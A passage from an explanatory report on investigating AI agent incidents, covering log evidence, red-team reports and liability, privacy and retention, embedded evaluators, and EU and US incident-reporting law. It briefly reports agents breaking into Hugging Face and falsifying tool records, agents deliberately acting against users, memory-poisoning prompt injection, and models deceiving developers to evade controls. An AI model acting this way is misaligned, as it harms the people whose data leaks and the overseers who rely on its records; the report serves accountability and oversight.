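With the six-entry harness log from earlier in the support case, the result might look like this:

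| Question | Truth | Investigators' answer | Support in the log | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the leak? | The filter returned the wrong record | The model confused two customers | None; the log omits what the database returned | Wrong; "cannot tell" was the right answer |
| Whose authority did the agent use? | Employee 23, who set it to work | Employee 17 | None; employee 17 only approved the draft | Wrong; "cannot tell" was the right answer |
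| What data left the company? | One customer's name, address and orders | The same | The full text of draft B | Right |

That log scored about 0.96 on Nian and colleagues' measure of fidelity, yet it supports only one of the three answers.

Scoring the support for an answer separately from its truth matters because investigators can guess well. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, gave two AI models the records of 64 actions by simulated banking agents and asked which earlier record each agent had cited. In 28 cases, the researchers had withheld the table needed to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a definite answer in 26 of these cases, and 22 of those answers were correct. Scoring only for truth would have given it credit for claims it couldn't support, which an opposing lawyer would quickly expose. A simple matching program answered or abstained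 correctly every time.

### Has anyone run one?

No published exercise for AI agents appears to combine all these steps, although several studies include some of them. The closest is the exoskeleton accident that Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged, but it involved a robot, and the volunteer investigators could interview witnesses.

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) staged known actions on the personal assistant OpenClaw, saved an image of the disk after each one, and compared what they recovered with what they had staged. The results show investigators where OpenClaw leaves evidence and that its session transcripts are the richest source. The study did not test whether investigators could solve a case with this evidence. Gruber and Hilgert also warn that identical inputs may leave different traces, so a company should stage the same failure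 more than once.

In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026), an analyst investigated eight attacks on five applications. In one, a research assistant had produced a report with false information. The log showed that the information came from a poisoned knowledge base, but not which function call had brought it in. Even after the analyst used the log to narrow the search, 1,518 candidate calls remained in the code. A new analysis tool reduced these to one, and the remedy was to add a log line recording the details of each file as it loads. The analyst found the entry point in all eight cases, but this doesn't show that production logs are adequate, because the analyst also had the source code and the study excluded agents that choose their own next step.

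Results are worse when the test is harder or there is less evidence. In *DiagChain* (2026), which scores AI investigators on 69 ordinary computer attacks, the best set-up completed only 39.6% of the steps without an earlier mistake. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) attempted to reconstruct three public agent incidents, including Replit's, and reached 57.1% completeness for each. Public evidence established who had acted and what the agent did, but not which policy applied or what limits the agent had. The companies' own logs may contain more.

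Governments have mostly rehearsed how people and organisations respond. CISA, the US cyber security agency, lists information sharing and response procedures as main objectives of its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The missed warnings at OpenAI show why such exercises are worthwhile, but people who only discuss an incident don't find out that their log lacks a field. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls forensic methods and tools for AI immature relative to the stakes, which seems fair. But a company doesn't have to wait for them to mature, because staging one leak and spending an afternoon investigating it would reveal the worst gaps in its records.

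### Test records and blame

Suppose the customer whose data leaked in June sues the support company, which has a test report from March. The testers had found that the agent sometimes mixed up customers, so the company added a database filter, retested the agent several hundred times without a leak, and kept the traces. If the June leak came through an unrelated fault, these records help show that the company took reasonable care, which is the usual question in a negligence claim.

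In another version, the testers found the same mix-up and someone opened a ticket, but nobody acted on it. The report shows that the company knew about the danger for three months. The report could also shift blame between companies. It helps the supplier if the supplier sent the finding with a fix that the support company never installed, and it helps the support company if the supplier never shared the finding.

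A good test result may be weaker evidence than it looks. CAISI's 11% and 81% came from the same agent, so a company that reran only old published attacks has shown little about how well its agent would withstand a determined attacker. A test of the supplier's standard version is also weak evidence about a copy that the deployer has given wider permissions.

All this gives a company a reason not to red-team its agents, since testing could produce an embarrassing report. Kirgis and colleagues observe a milder form of the problem in evaluation, where reading logs takes time and money and hardly anyone is held accountable for skipping it. Ignorance is not a complete defence, since a court can ask what a careful company would have found, and two large public competitions have made it difficult to call prompt injection unforeseeable. But the customer will find it harder to prove the case without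 an internal document.

US evidence law already deals with a similar incentive. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops a plaintiff from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies don't put off repairs. The rule doesn't protect a red-team report written before the accident. Extending it to all test reports would deprive victims of their best evidence against a company that ignored a known danger. A better approach would give companies credit for promptly fixing the problems they find and count the absence of any testing against them.

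An outside tester who plants text in an email to see whether a company's agent will leak data could lose their account or be sued for unauthorised access. The competitions avoided this risk by inviting the attacks and simulating the tools, but that leaves the testing of live agents to people the company has chosen.

Researchers have proposed safe harbours, in which a company promises not to sue or ban testers who follow published rules. Such rules might require testers to use their own accounts where possible, stop once they have proved a weakness exists, delete their copies of other people's data, and report privately before publishing. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is less clear whether it covers someone testing for failures that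 aren't security flaws, such as an agent that treats some customers unfairly. Testers should keep complete, timestamped logs of their own requests, because they may have to prove, for example, that they stopped after the first leaked record.

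## Privacy, secrecy and access for investigators

A complete log of the support run would contain the other customer's leaked name, address and order history several times, in the database result and in the drafts, along with similar details about everyone else who wrote to the inbox. Agent logs can also contain passwords, access tokens and system prompts that a supplier regards as trade secrets. An attacker who breaks into the log store gets all of this in one place, and every copy made for an investigator is another target. Experts who advised Pustozerova and colleagues warned that incident reports could themselves leak data and that attackers might go after the systems that receive them.

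### What data-protection law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any log that someone could link to an identifiable person, which includes nearly every log of a support agent. A company has to state why it collects the data and may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. If the support company keeps its log for security, it can't simply use the log to rank employees by how fast they approve drafts. The company may collect only the data its purpose requires and keep it in identifiable form only as long as the purpose lasts. The GDPR sets no number of days, so the company has to justify its own period with more than the hope that the data might prove useful.

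Customers can ask for a copy of their data. The leaked email contains one customer's details and went to another, so if either of them asked for a copy, the company would have to respond without exposing the other person again. Customers can also ask for deletion, but the company may refuse where it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to establish, pursue or defend a legal claim. A customer who wants to sue can instead ask the company to keep the data but restrict its use. Without the customer's consent, the company can then use the data for little except legal claims.

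A company can therefore keep evidence past its normal deletion date for a lawful investigation. It should record which runs it is holding, why it needs them, who may read them and when it will review the decision. A hold on one run and its connected records is easier to defend than a hold on every customer's correspondence. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but California's privacy law also grants a right to deletion, with exceptions for purposes such as security.

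These exceptions help only after someone has noticed a problem. Until then, the company has no particular reason to keep one run rather than another, and ordinary deletion continues.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York over the use of its articles to train models, and news organisations argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence of the model reproducing their work. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order halted deletion for almost all users.

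OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. It objected that the order forced it to break promises to users who had nothing to do with the case, and that nobody had shown users were deleting chats to hide infringement. One user who tried to intervene called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected the comparison because the order only required a private company to keep data for a limited purpose in litigation. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or business customers whose agreements meant OpenAI stored nothing.

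The parties later agreed to end the arrangement, and Wang approved their agreement on 9 October. OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chats ended as of 26 September, but the company still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the plaintiffs identified.

The dispute then turned to whether OpenAI had to hand over the logs. OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, but later proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample in November 2025, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. The courts relied on the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting who could see it. The sampled conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so all of them predated the preservation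 order.

A random sample suits questions about patterns, such as how often a model reproduces newspaper articles. It would be nearly useless for the support leak, where the investigator needs the record of one particular run. For that kind of incident, a narrow hold provides better evidence and is less intrusive.

### Retention periods and slow harm

Model providers' standard terms give an investigator little time. Their published documents from 2025 set these periods:

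| Service | Standard period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's developer interface | Up to 30 days for logs that OpenAI keeps to detect abuse | Zero retention for approved customers; some features store files or conversations separately |
| Anthropic's developer interface | Deletion within 30 days | Zero retention by agreement; up to two years for text flagged as breaking the usage policy, and seven years for the safety scores |
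| Google's Gemini developer interface | 55 days for logs kept to detect abuse | Google's separate cloud platform lets customers arrange zero retention |
| Anthropic's consumer accounts | Deleted chats removed within 30 days | Up to five years if the user lets Anthropic train on the chats |

Providers change these terms, sometimes drastically. A single revision in August 2025 introduced the five-year period for consumers. A deployer should save a copy of the terms that apply to each deployment, because an investigator will want to know which records the provider was supposed to have on the day of the incident.

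Even under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic's terms let it keep the results of its safety classifiers, so an investigator might learn that a classifier had flagged a run but not what the run contained. These agreements limit only the provider's copy. A deployer with such an agreement can still keep its own harness log and should assume that no other log exists.

Some harm appears only after all of these retention periods have ended. Suppose an attacker's email plants a false instruction in the support agent's memory on 5 January, and the instruction causes a leak on 10 August. A provider that deletes records after 30 days would have deleted its record of the email by 4 February. If the company keeps its own logs for six months, its copy would have been gone by early July. The investigator would find the instruction in memory with a pointer to an email that no longer exists. Pustozerova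 and colleagues object that the six-month minimum in EU law can run out before anyone recognises a gradual compromise. In a real case, Anthropic found its January break-in about seven months later, in transcripts it still had.

Keeping every log for years would solve this but seriously harm privacy. Keeping only the sources of memory entries, and deleting each source when its entry is deleted, is easier to justify under the GDPR, because a source is needed for exactly as long as its entry exists.

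### Technical compromises

A company can reduce what its log reveals in several ways, but each removes some evidence. Suppose draft B told customer A that an order would go to customer B's address.

| Technique | What remains in the log | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Blank redaction at capture | "Your order will go to [ADDRESS]" | Whether the address belonged to the right customer |
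| Redaction with consistent codes | "Your order will go to [ADDRESS OF CUSTOMER B]", sent to customer A | The real identities, unless someone keeps the lookup table |
| Encryption, after the key is gone | Unreadable text, with its time and length | The whole message |
| Tiered retention, after the full text expires | The time, tool, result and approval | The wording, including any hidden instructions |
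| Fingerprint only | A short hash | The message, unless a copy survives elsewhere |
| Selective disclosure | The fields the company chose to show | Anything important in the other fields |

Replacing customer details with blanks can hide the error that caused a complaint, such as a mix-up between customers. Consistent codes give each customer the same label throughout the log, so an analyst can see the mix-up without learning anyone's name. The redaction software still has to recognise every name and address, and it will miss some in free text. It may also delete part of an attack from the log if the hidden instructions look like a password. Under the GDPR, the coded log remains personal data for a company that holds the table linking codes to customers.

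Encrypting each customer's records with a separate key makes deletion much easier, because destroying the key also makes every backup unreadable. If the hash chain covers the encrypted text, the company can still verify the chain after destroying the key. But the leaked email concerns both customer A and customer B. If the company encrypted it with A's key, destroying that key at A's request would also destroy B's evidence, so the company needs to check for open complaints and legal holds before it destroys any key. It should also store the keys separately from the logs, ideally with a different team, so that someone who steals the logs doesn't also get the keys.

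Tiered retention keeps the full text for a short time and a less detailed record for longer. A company can also keep a small random sample of complete runs for longer. If it keeps 1% of runs for two years and a hiring agent treats 5,000 applicants unfairly, the sample should include about 50 of those cases, which is probably enough to find a pattern. But the sample has a 99% chance of missing a leak that happened only once.

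Fingerprints protect privacy less than they seem to, because anyone can guess the original data and check whether its fingerprint matches. A computer making a million guesses a second could try all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in under three hours and find the one behind a plain fingerprint. Mixing a secret key into the fingerprint prevents this, but then an investigator needs the key to check a copy of the original.

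With selective disclosure, a company can prove that the fields it reveals are authentic without showing the rest, but the proof gives no information about what the company withheld. An investigator should therefore be able to choose some entries at random, much as Wijk and colleagues did when they discovered that OpenAI's second set of transcripts was incomplete.

### Company reports, privilege and invited reviews

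Someone still has to read the sensitive parts of the logs. Ezell and colleagues propose that public reports contain less information than the logs investigators can request. This leaves open who counts as an investigator and what investigators may publish.

The company can start investigating at once without anyone's permission, but it also chooses what to look for and what to leave out. After a serious incident, its lawyers often hire the technical investigators so that it can claim legal privilege, or the related protection for material prepared for a lawsuit, and keep the report confidential. This doesn't always work in US courts. Capital One's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate the bank's 2019 data breach, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one without any lawsuit. Privilege also doesn't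 protect the underlying facts, so the support company could not hide its harness log by sending it to a lawyer. It could perhaps keep the explanation of the log secret, which is the part other companies could learn from.

Invited reviewers depend on the terms the company accepts, which varied across METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic. In a March review of a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) described five redactions, four labelled as protecting intellectual property. It found that one of those four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive. It thought that publishing the redacted passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it had a reservation about one of them.

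For a later review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. An unused veto can still affect a review, since the reviewers know about it while they write. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could again redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. This is an improvement because readers can at least tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

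### Embedded evaluators

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information is too useful to attackers or competitors to publish, so outsiders should examine it and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received equipment and workspace from Anthropic. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

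OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire analyses models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The clearest accounts of the terms of the assessments are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes further statements by the parties.

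| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Began in October 2026 | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models with raw reasoning traces, selected evaluations, many transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
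| Limits on publication | No veto | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff. Disputes can be escalated to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings.

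Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

The ban on publishing about internal models would matter greatly in an incident investigation. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Under Transluce's terms, findings about such a model would go to the board's committee, but neither to the public nor to the next company whose systems an agent might break into. The pilot covers alignment evaluations, not incidents, but anyone using it as a template for incident investigations would need to remove this restriction.

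Outsiders can't always check a well-placed evaluator's conclusions. In November, a House of Commons committee asked for the full version of METR's report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December because the missing material could help other developers advance faster. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument, since Anthropic's reason for secrecy concerns competitors, who would not see a confidential copy unless the committee leaked it.

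Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a more general reason to distrust private verification. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so an evaluator can't check a company against an accepted standard as an accountant can. Other experts need to see the evidence to judge whether the evaluator's reasoning is sound. This applies less to a simple incident. One competent investigator can establish in private whether the support company sent an email to the wrong person.

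### Independent investigation and compulsory access

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of serious misalignment incidents, according to its *Updates*. METR wants investigators to find out under what conditions the agent misbehaved, whether it deceived people or colluded with other copies of itself, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that METR would accept narrower early investigations to establish basic facts sooner.

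Under the proposal, investigators would not only read logs but also interview staff, rerun the models in similar situations, and search training data for earlier examples. In the most thorough cases, they would have the developer remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Few companies that only deploy an agent could provide this, because they don't have the model. METR's earlier review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so investigators would also have to choose which cases deserve this much work.

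Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. That supports access during development, but all the access described so far is voluntary, so a company can choose its examiners and refuse others. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute in September, a month before it announced METR's employee-like access.

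Regulators can compel cooperation within their own field. Under the GDPR, a data-protection authority can demand the personal data and other information it needs, so it could obtain the support company's log. It would have to decide whether the company had protected customer data, but might not need to explain why the model confused two customers.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents to prevent more of them, not to assign liability. It can demand records and testimony. Manufacturers and airlines contribute technical staff to its investigations, but the board excludes lawyers and insurers. US law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages and restricts the release of cockpit voice recordings. These rules give people a reason to speak openly, and victims can still sue using other evidence. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed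 a similar national board for algorithms.

The model would need changes for AI agents. A cockpit recording mostly contains the voices of a few crew members at work, whereas an agent's log may contain thousands of strangers' private messages. A government body with easy access to such logs could become a means of surveillance. Stored copies would also attract thieves. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two attacks on METR's own systems that spring. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, attackers probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information was obtained in either attack. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) explains that METR already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses code names for the most sensitive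 work.

Compulsory access could also lead companies to record less, to avoid creating logs that might embarrass them. Small deployers might struggle with the cost of an investigation that a large developer could easily afford. These arguments are good ones against giving officials a permanent connection to every company's logs, but they are weaker against a power that applies only after serious harm, starts with an order to preserve specific records, and lets investigators read those records on the company's premises. A duty to keep basic logs, which some laws already impose, would remove most of the advantage of recording nothing.

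No accident board would investigate a single misdirected support email, so the customer would have to rely on a data-protection authority or on a court that can order disclosure in a damages claim. Either could act too late if the company deletes its logs after 30 days. The customer's best step is to write to the company at once, identify the email, and ask it to keep the logs of the agent's run.

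## Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

In most places, no AI law requires the company with the support inbox to have a log that the customer could ask it to preserve. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires automatic logs, a minimum retention period, monitoring and incident reports, but mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several of these duties.

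### When an agent is high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them, so an agent is high-risk if it meets the same tests as any other system. It can qualify as a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or through a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that Annex III covers only specified uses, not every system in those sectors. For example, it lists filtering job applications but not booking interview rooms.

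Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider (the Act's term for the developer that markets a system) sets out in its instructions and marketing. This works well for software with one job, but a general-purpose agent can both order stationery and read CVs, and its provider may never have named a high-risk use. If a company uses the agent to screen job applicants, the company changes the intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties, including logging, even though it did not build the software.

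The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, requires the original provider to help a company that turns its system into a high-risk one by supplying documentation, known failure modes and technical access. The provider owes no help if it has clearly specified that customers must not do this, which it can do with one sentence in its terms. The company would then have duties it may be unable to fulfil, which is a good reason not to use the agent that way. An employee could still use it that way with a single prompt, and the company might not notice.

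The support agent answers questions about orders, which is not an Annex III use. Its maker and deployer would therefore have no high-risk duties even after the postponed rules take effect.

### What the Act requires

| Article | Who | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
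| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months | Same |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, report problems, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Same |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | 2 August 2026, with a large exemption for existing systems |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Same as Article 72 |

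According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 12*, the EU AI Act requires the log to record events relevant to three purposes: spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the deployer. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the names of the people who verified the result. No rule requires a hiring agent's log to name its human reviewers.

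Pustozerova and colleagues point out that none of the logging articles specifies fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A regulator could reasonably argue that Article 12 covers tool calls anyway, because it is hard to spot an agent's risks without a record of them. A provider could answer that inputs and final outputs are enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log with tool calls, model versions and errors falls short when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The paper's account of what an investigator needs is persuasive, but it asks for much more than the wording of Article 12 does.

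Articles 19 and 26 both require a company to keep logs for at least six months, but only logs under its own control. If a supplier hosts the agent, the deployer may not control any logs. A company that only rents out the underlying model is neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, so these articles don't require it to keep any logs. The best remedy is the written agreement that Article 25 requires between the provider of a high-risk system and those who supply its models and tools. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs, and it could also set a retention period for the model host's logs. The Omnibus added fines for breaching the Article 25 duty.

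*Article 26* (European Commission online text) also requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent people. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

**Article 72** requires a monitoring plan. The Commission was going to prescribe a binding template for the plan, but the Omnibus replaced that template with guidance and a voluntary one, due by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers three months to use the guidance before the Annex III rules start.

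### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident under the Act is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 73*, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident in ordinary cases, within 10 days for a death, and within 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete.

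These reporting periods can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, "where applicable", so a deployer that delays telling the provider could use up the provider's time. To prevent this, Article 26 requires the deployer to inform the provider immediately. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it has to report under Article 73 itself. The draft form in the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has separate fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realised it was reportable. A company should therefore log how it handles a complaint as well as the agent's run.

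After reporting, the provider has to investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that reinstalled the harness straight after a serious incident, for instance, could break this rule.

Pustozerova and colleagues note that compromise alone doesn't trigger the reporting duty. An attacker could control an agent for a month, and the provider would not have to report it unless one of the listed harms followed. The duty also excludes near misses. The researchers contrast this with EU aviation law, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details from reports and protects the people who file them from punishment. That regime would suit agents well, because a blocked attack on one company's agent is a useful warning to others that use the same software.

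Reports normally go to a national authority, but they go to the Commission's AI Office if the same company or group of companies makes both the agent and its underlying model. The Omnibus lets the AI Office order such companies to retain data and documents, explain their systems and admit inspectors, who can copy records. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. An order to retain data could prevent a log from being routinely deleted, but the Office can issue one only to check compliance with the Act. The Act has few rules for agents that are not high-risk, so the grounds for an order covering them would be narrow.

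### Does Article 73 apply yet?

Formally, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and Articles 12, 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they follow the Act's general start date, which the Omnibus left unchanged. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms this. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives the same reading and adds that the Omnibus brought the duties in both articles forward for most Annex I products.

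It is much harder to name a provider that Article 73 binds today. The amended Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the Chapter III rules start, unless their design changes significantly from then on. The exemption covers the whole Act except the prohibited practices, so a hiring agent on sale now would be exempt from both Article 73 and the logging rules. The article that defines "high-risk" doesn't apply yet either.

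There is also some support for reading Article 73 as binding before December 2027. Otherwise its start date would have no purpose, and the recitals (the law's stated reasons) justify the delay only for the Chapter III duties. But the exemption's wording gives a provider a good defence for not reporting. A cautious provider should report anyway, since the first notice can be short, but a victim shouldn't count on the provider doing so.

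Under the exemption, a company that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could sell it for years without the required logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Commercial agents change often, but the Act doesn't make clear whether a new model or system prompt counts as a significant change in design.

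### Logging standards

A company would normally turn to a harmonised standard to learn what Article 12 requires in practice. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it complies with the matching part of the Act. The main candidate for logging is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that reached the draft stage in 2025 and that the European standards bodies planned to adopt. In July 2026, the Omnibus still gave the delay in standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

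Related standards don't fill the gap. Pustozerova and colleagues describe ISO/IEC 8200, on making AI systems controllable from outside, and ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, but neither is about logs. Following a technical format such as OpenTelemetry doesn't create a presumption of compliance either.

The European Commission's guidance on incident reports has also been late. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft for consultation on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

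### Incidents involving the most capable models

The EU, California and New York have separate reporting rules for developers of the most capable models, regardless of how customers use the models. These rules matter for agents because, as the Commission notes, a model's autonomy and tool use can determine whether it is classed as a "systemic risk" under the AI Act.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
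|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10^25 computing operations in training, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | More than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Close to California's |
| Start | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for a first report | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
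| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The European deadlines come from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary and which Meta declined to sign. Developers that haven't signed have not agreed to report within a set number of days, but Article 55 still requires them to document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Act legal also cites the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

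Pustozerova and colleagues consider the Code the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting, and say it reflects the fact that companies can't reconstruct everything after an incident. Signatories must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved. They must keep the documentation for at least five years. The Code doesn't tell a business that deploys an agent what to log, so a developer may have to write its report without the deployer's evidence.

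California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is theft of or tampering with model weights, and the second is loss of control of a model. Each counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

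Under these definitions, the break-in at Hugging Face might not have been reportable in California. Nobody has reported an injury or damage close to a billion dollars. The deception category could apply, but it is debatable whether falsified tool records materially increased catastrophic risk. The Code fits better because it expressly covers cyberattacks. If it also covers models in an internal evaluation, its five-day reporting period would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents were involved.

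New York's legislature first passed a broader definition of a reportable incident, which would have included a model acting autonomously without a user's request if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, so New York will get reports faster, but on fewer kinds of incident. Neither state's law covers ordinary deployers or specifies what an agent's log must contain. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a victim could not obtain one through a records request.

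### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026 and updated in May, advises companies to limit an agent's tools and permissions, give it an identity linked to a responsible person or department, choose the points where a human must approve an action, and monitor the agent after launch. An investigator would learn more from a company that followed this advice than from one that did the minimum under Article 12 of the EU AI Act.

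The framework is voluntary and sets no binding retention period or reporting deadline. Its main effect may come through contracts. A company buying an AI support agent could require the supplier to follow the framework, and sue if the supplier kept no usable logs.

### What securities traders have to record

EU securities law shows how detailed a logging duty can be. Since January 2018, investment firms have had to report their trades to regulators and identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that executed the trade. Each algorithm has its own identifying code. High-frequency trading firms must also keep a record of every order in time sequence, including cancelled orders.

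| | EU securities trading | AI Act, most high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | A long fixed list | None prescribed |
| Who decided and who carried it out | Separate codes for each person or algorithm | No explicit requirement |
| Abandoned attempts | High-frequency firms keep cancelled orders | No explicit requirement |
| Clocks | Within 100 microseconds of standard time for high-frequency trading | No accuracy requirement |
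| Retention | Five years | At least six months |
| Regulator's access | Routine reports of completed trades | On request, or after a serious incident |

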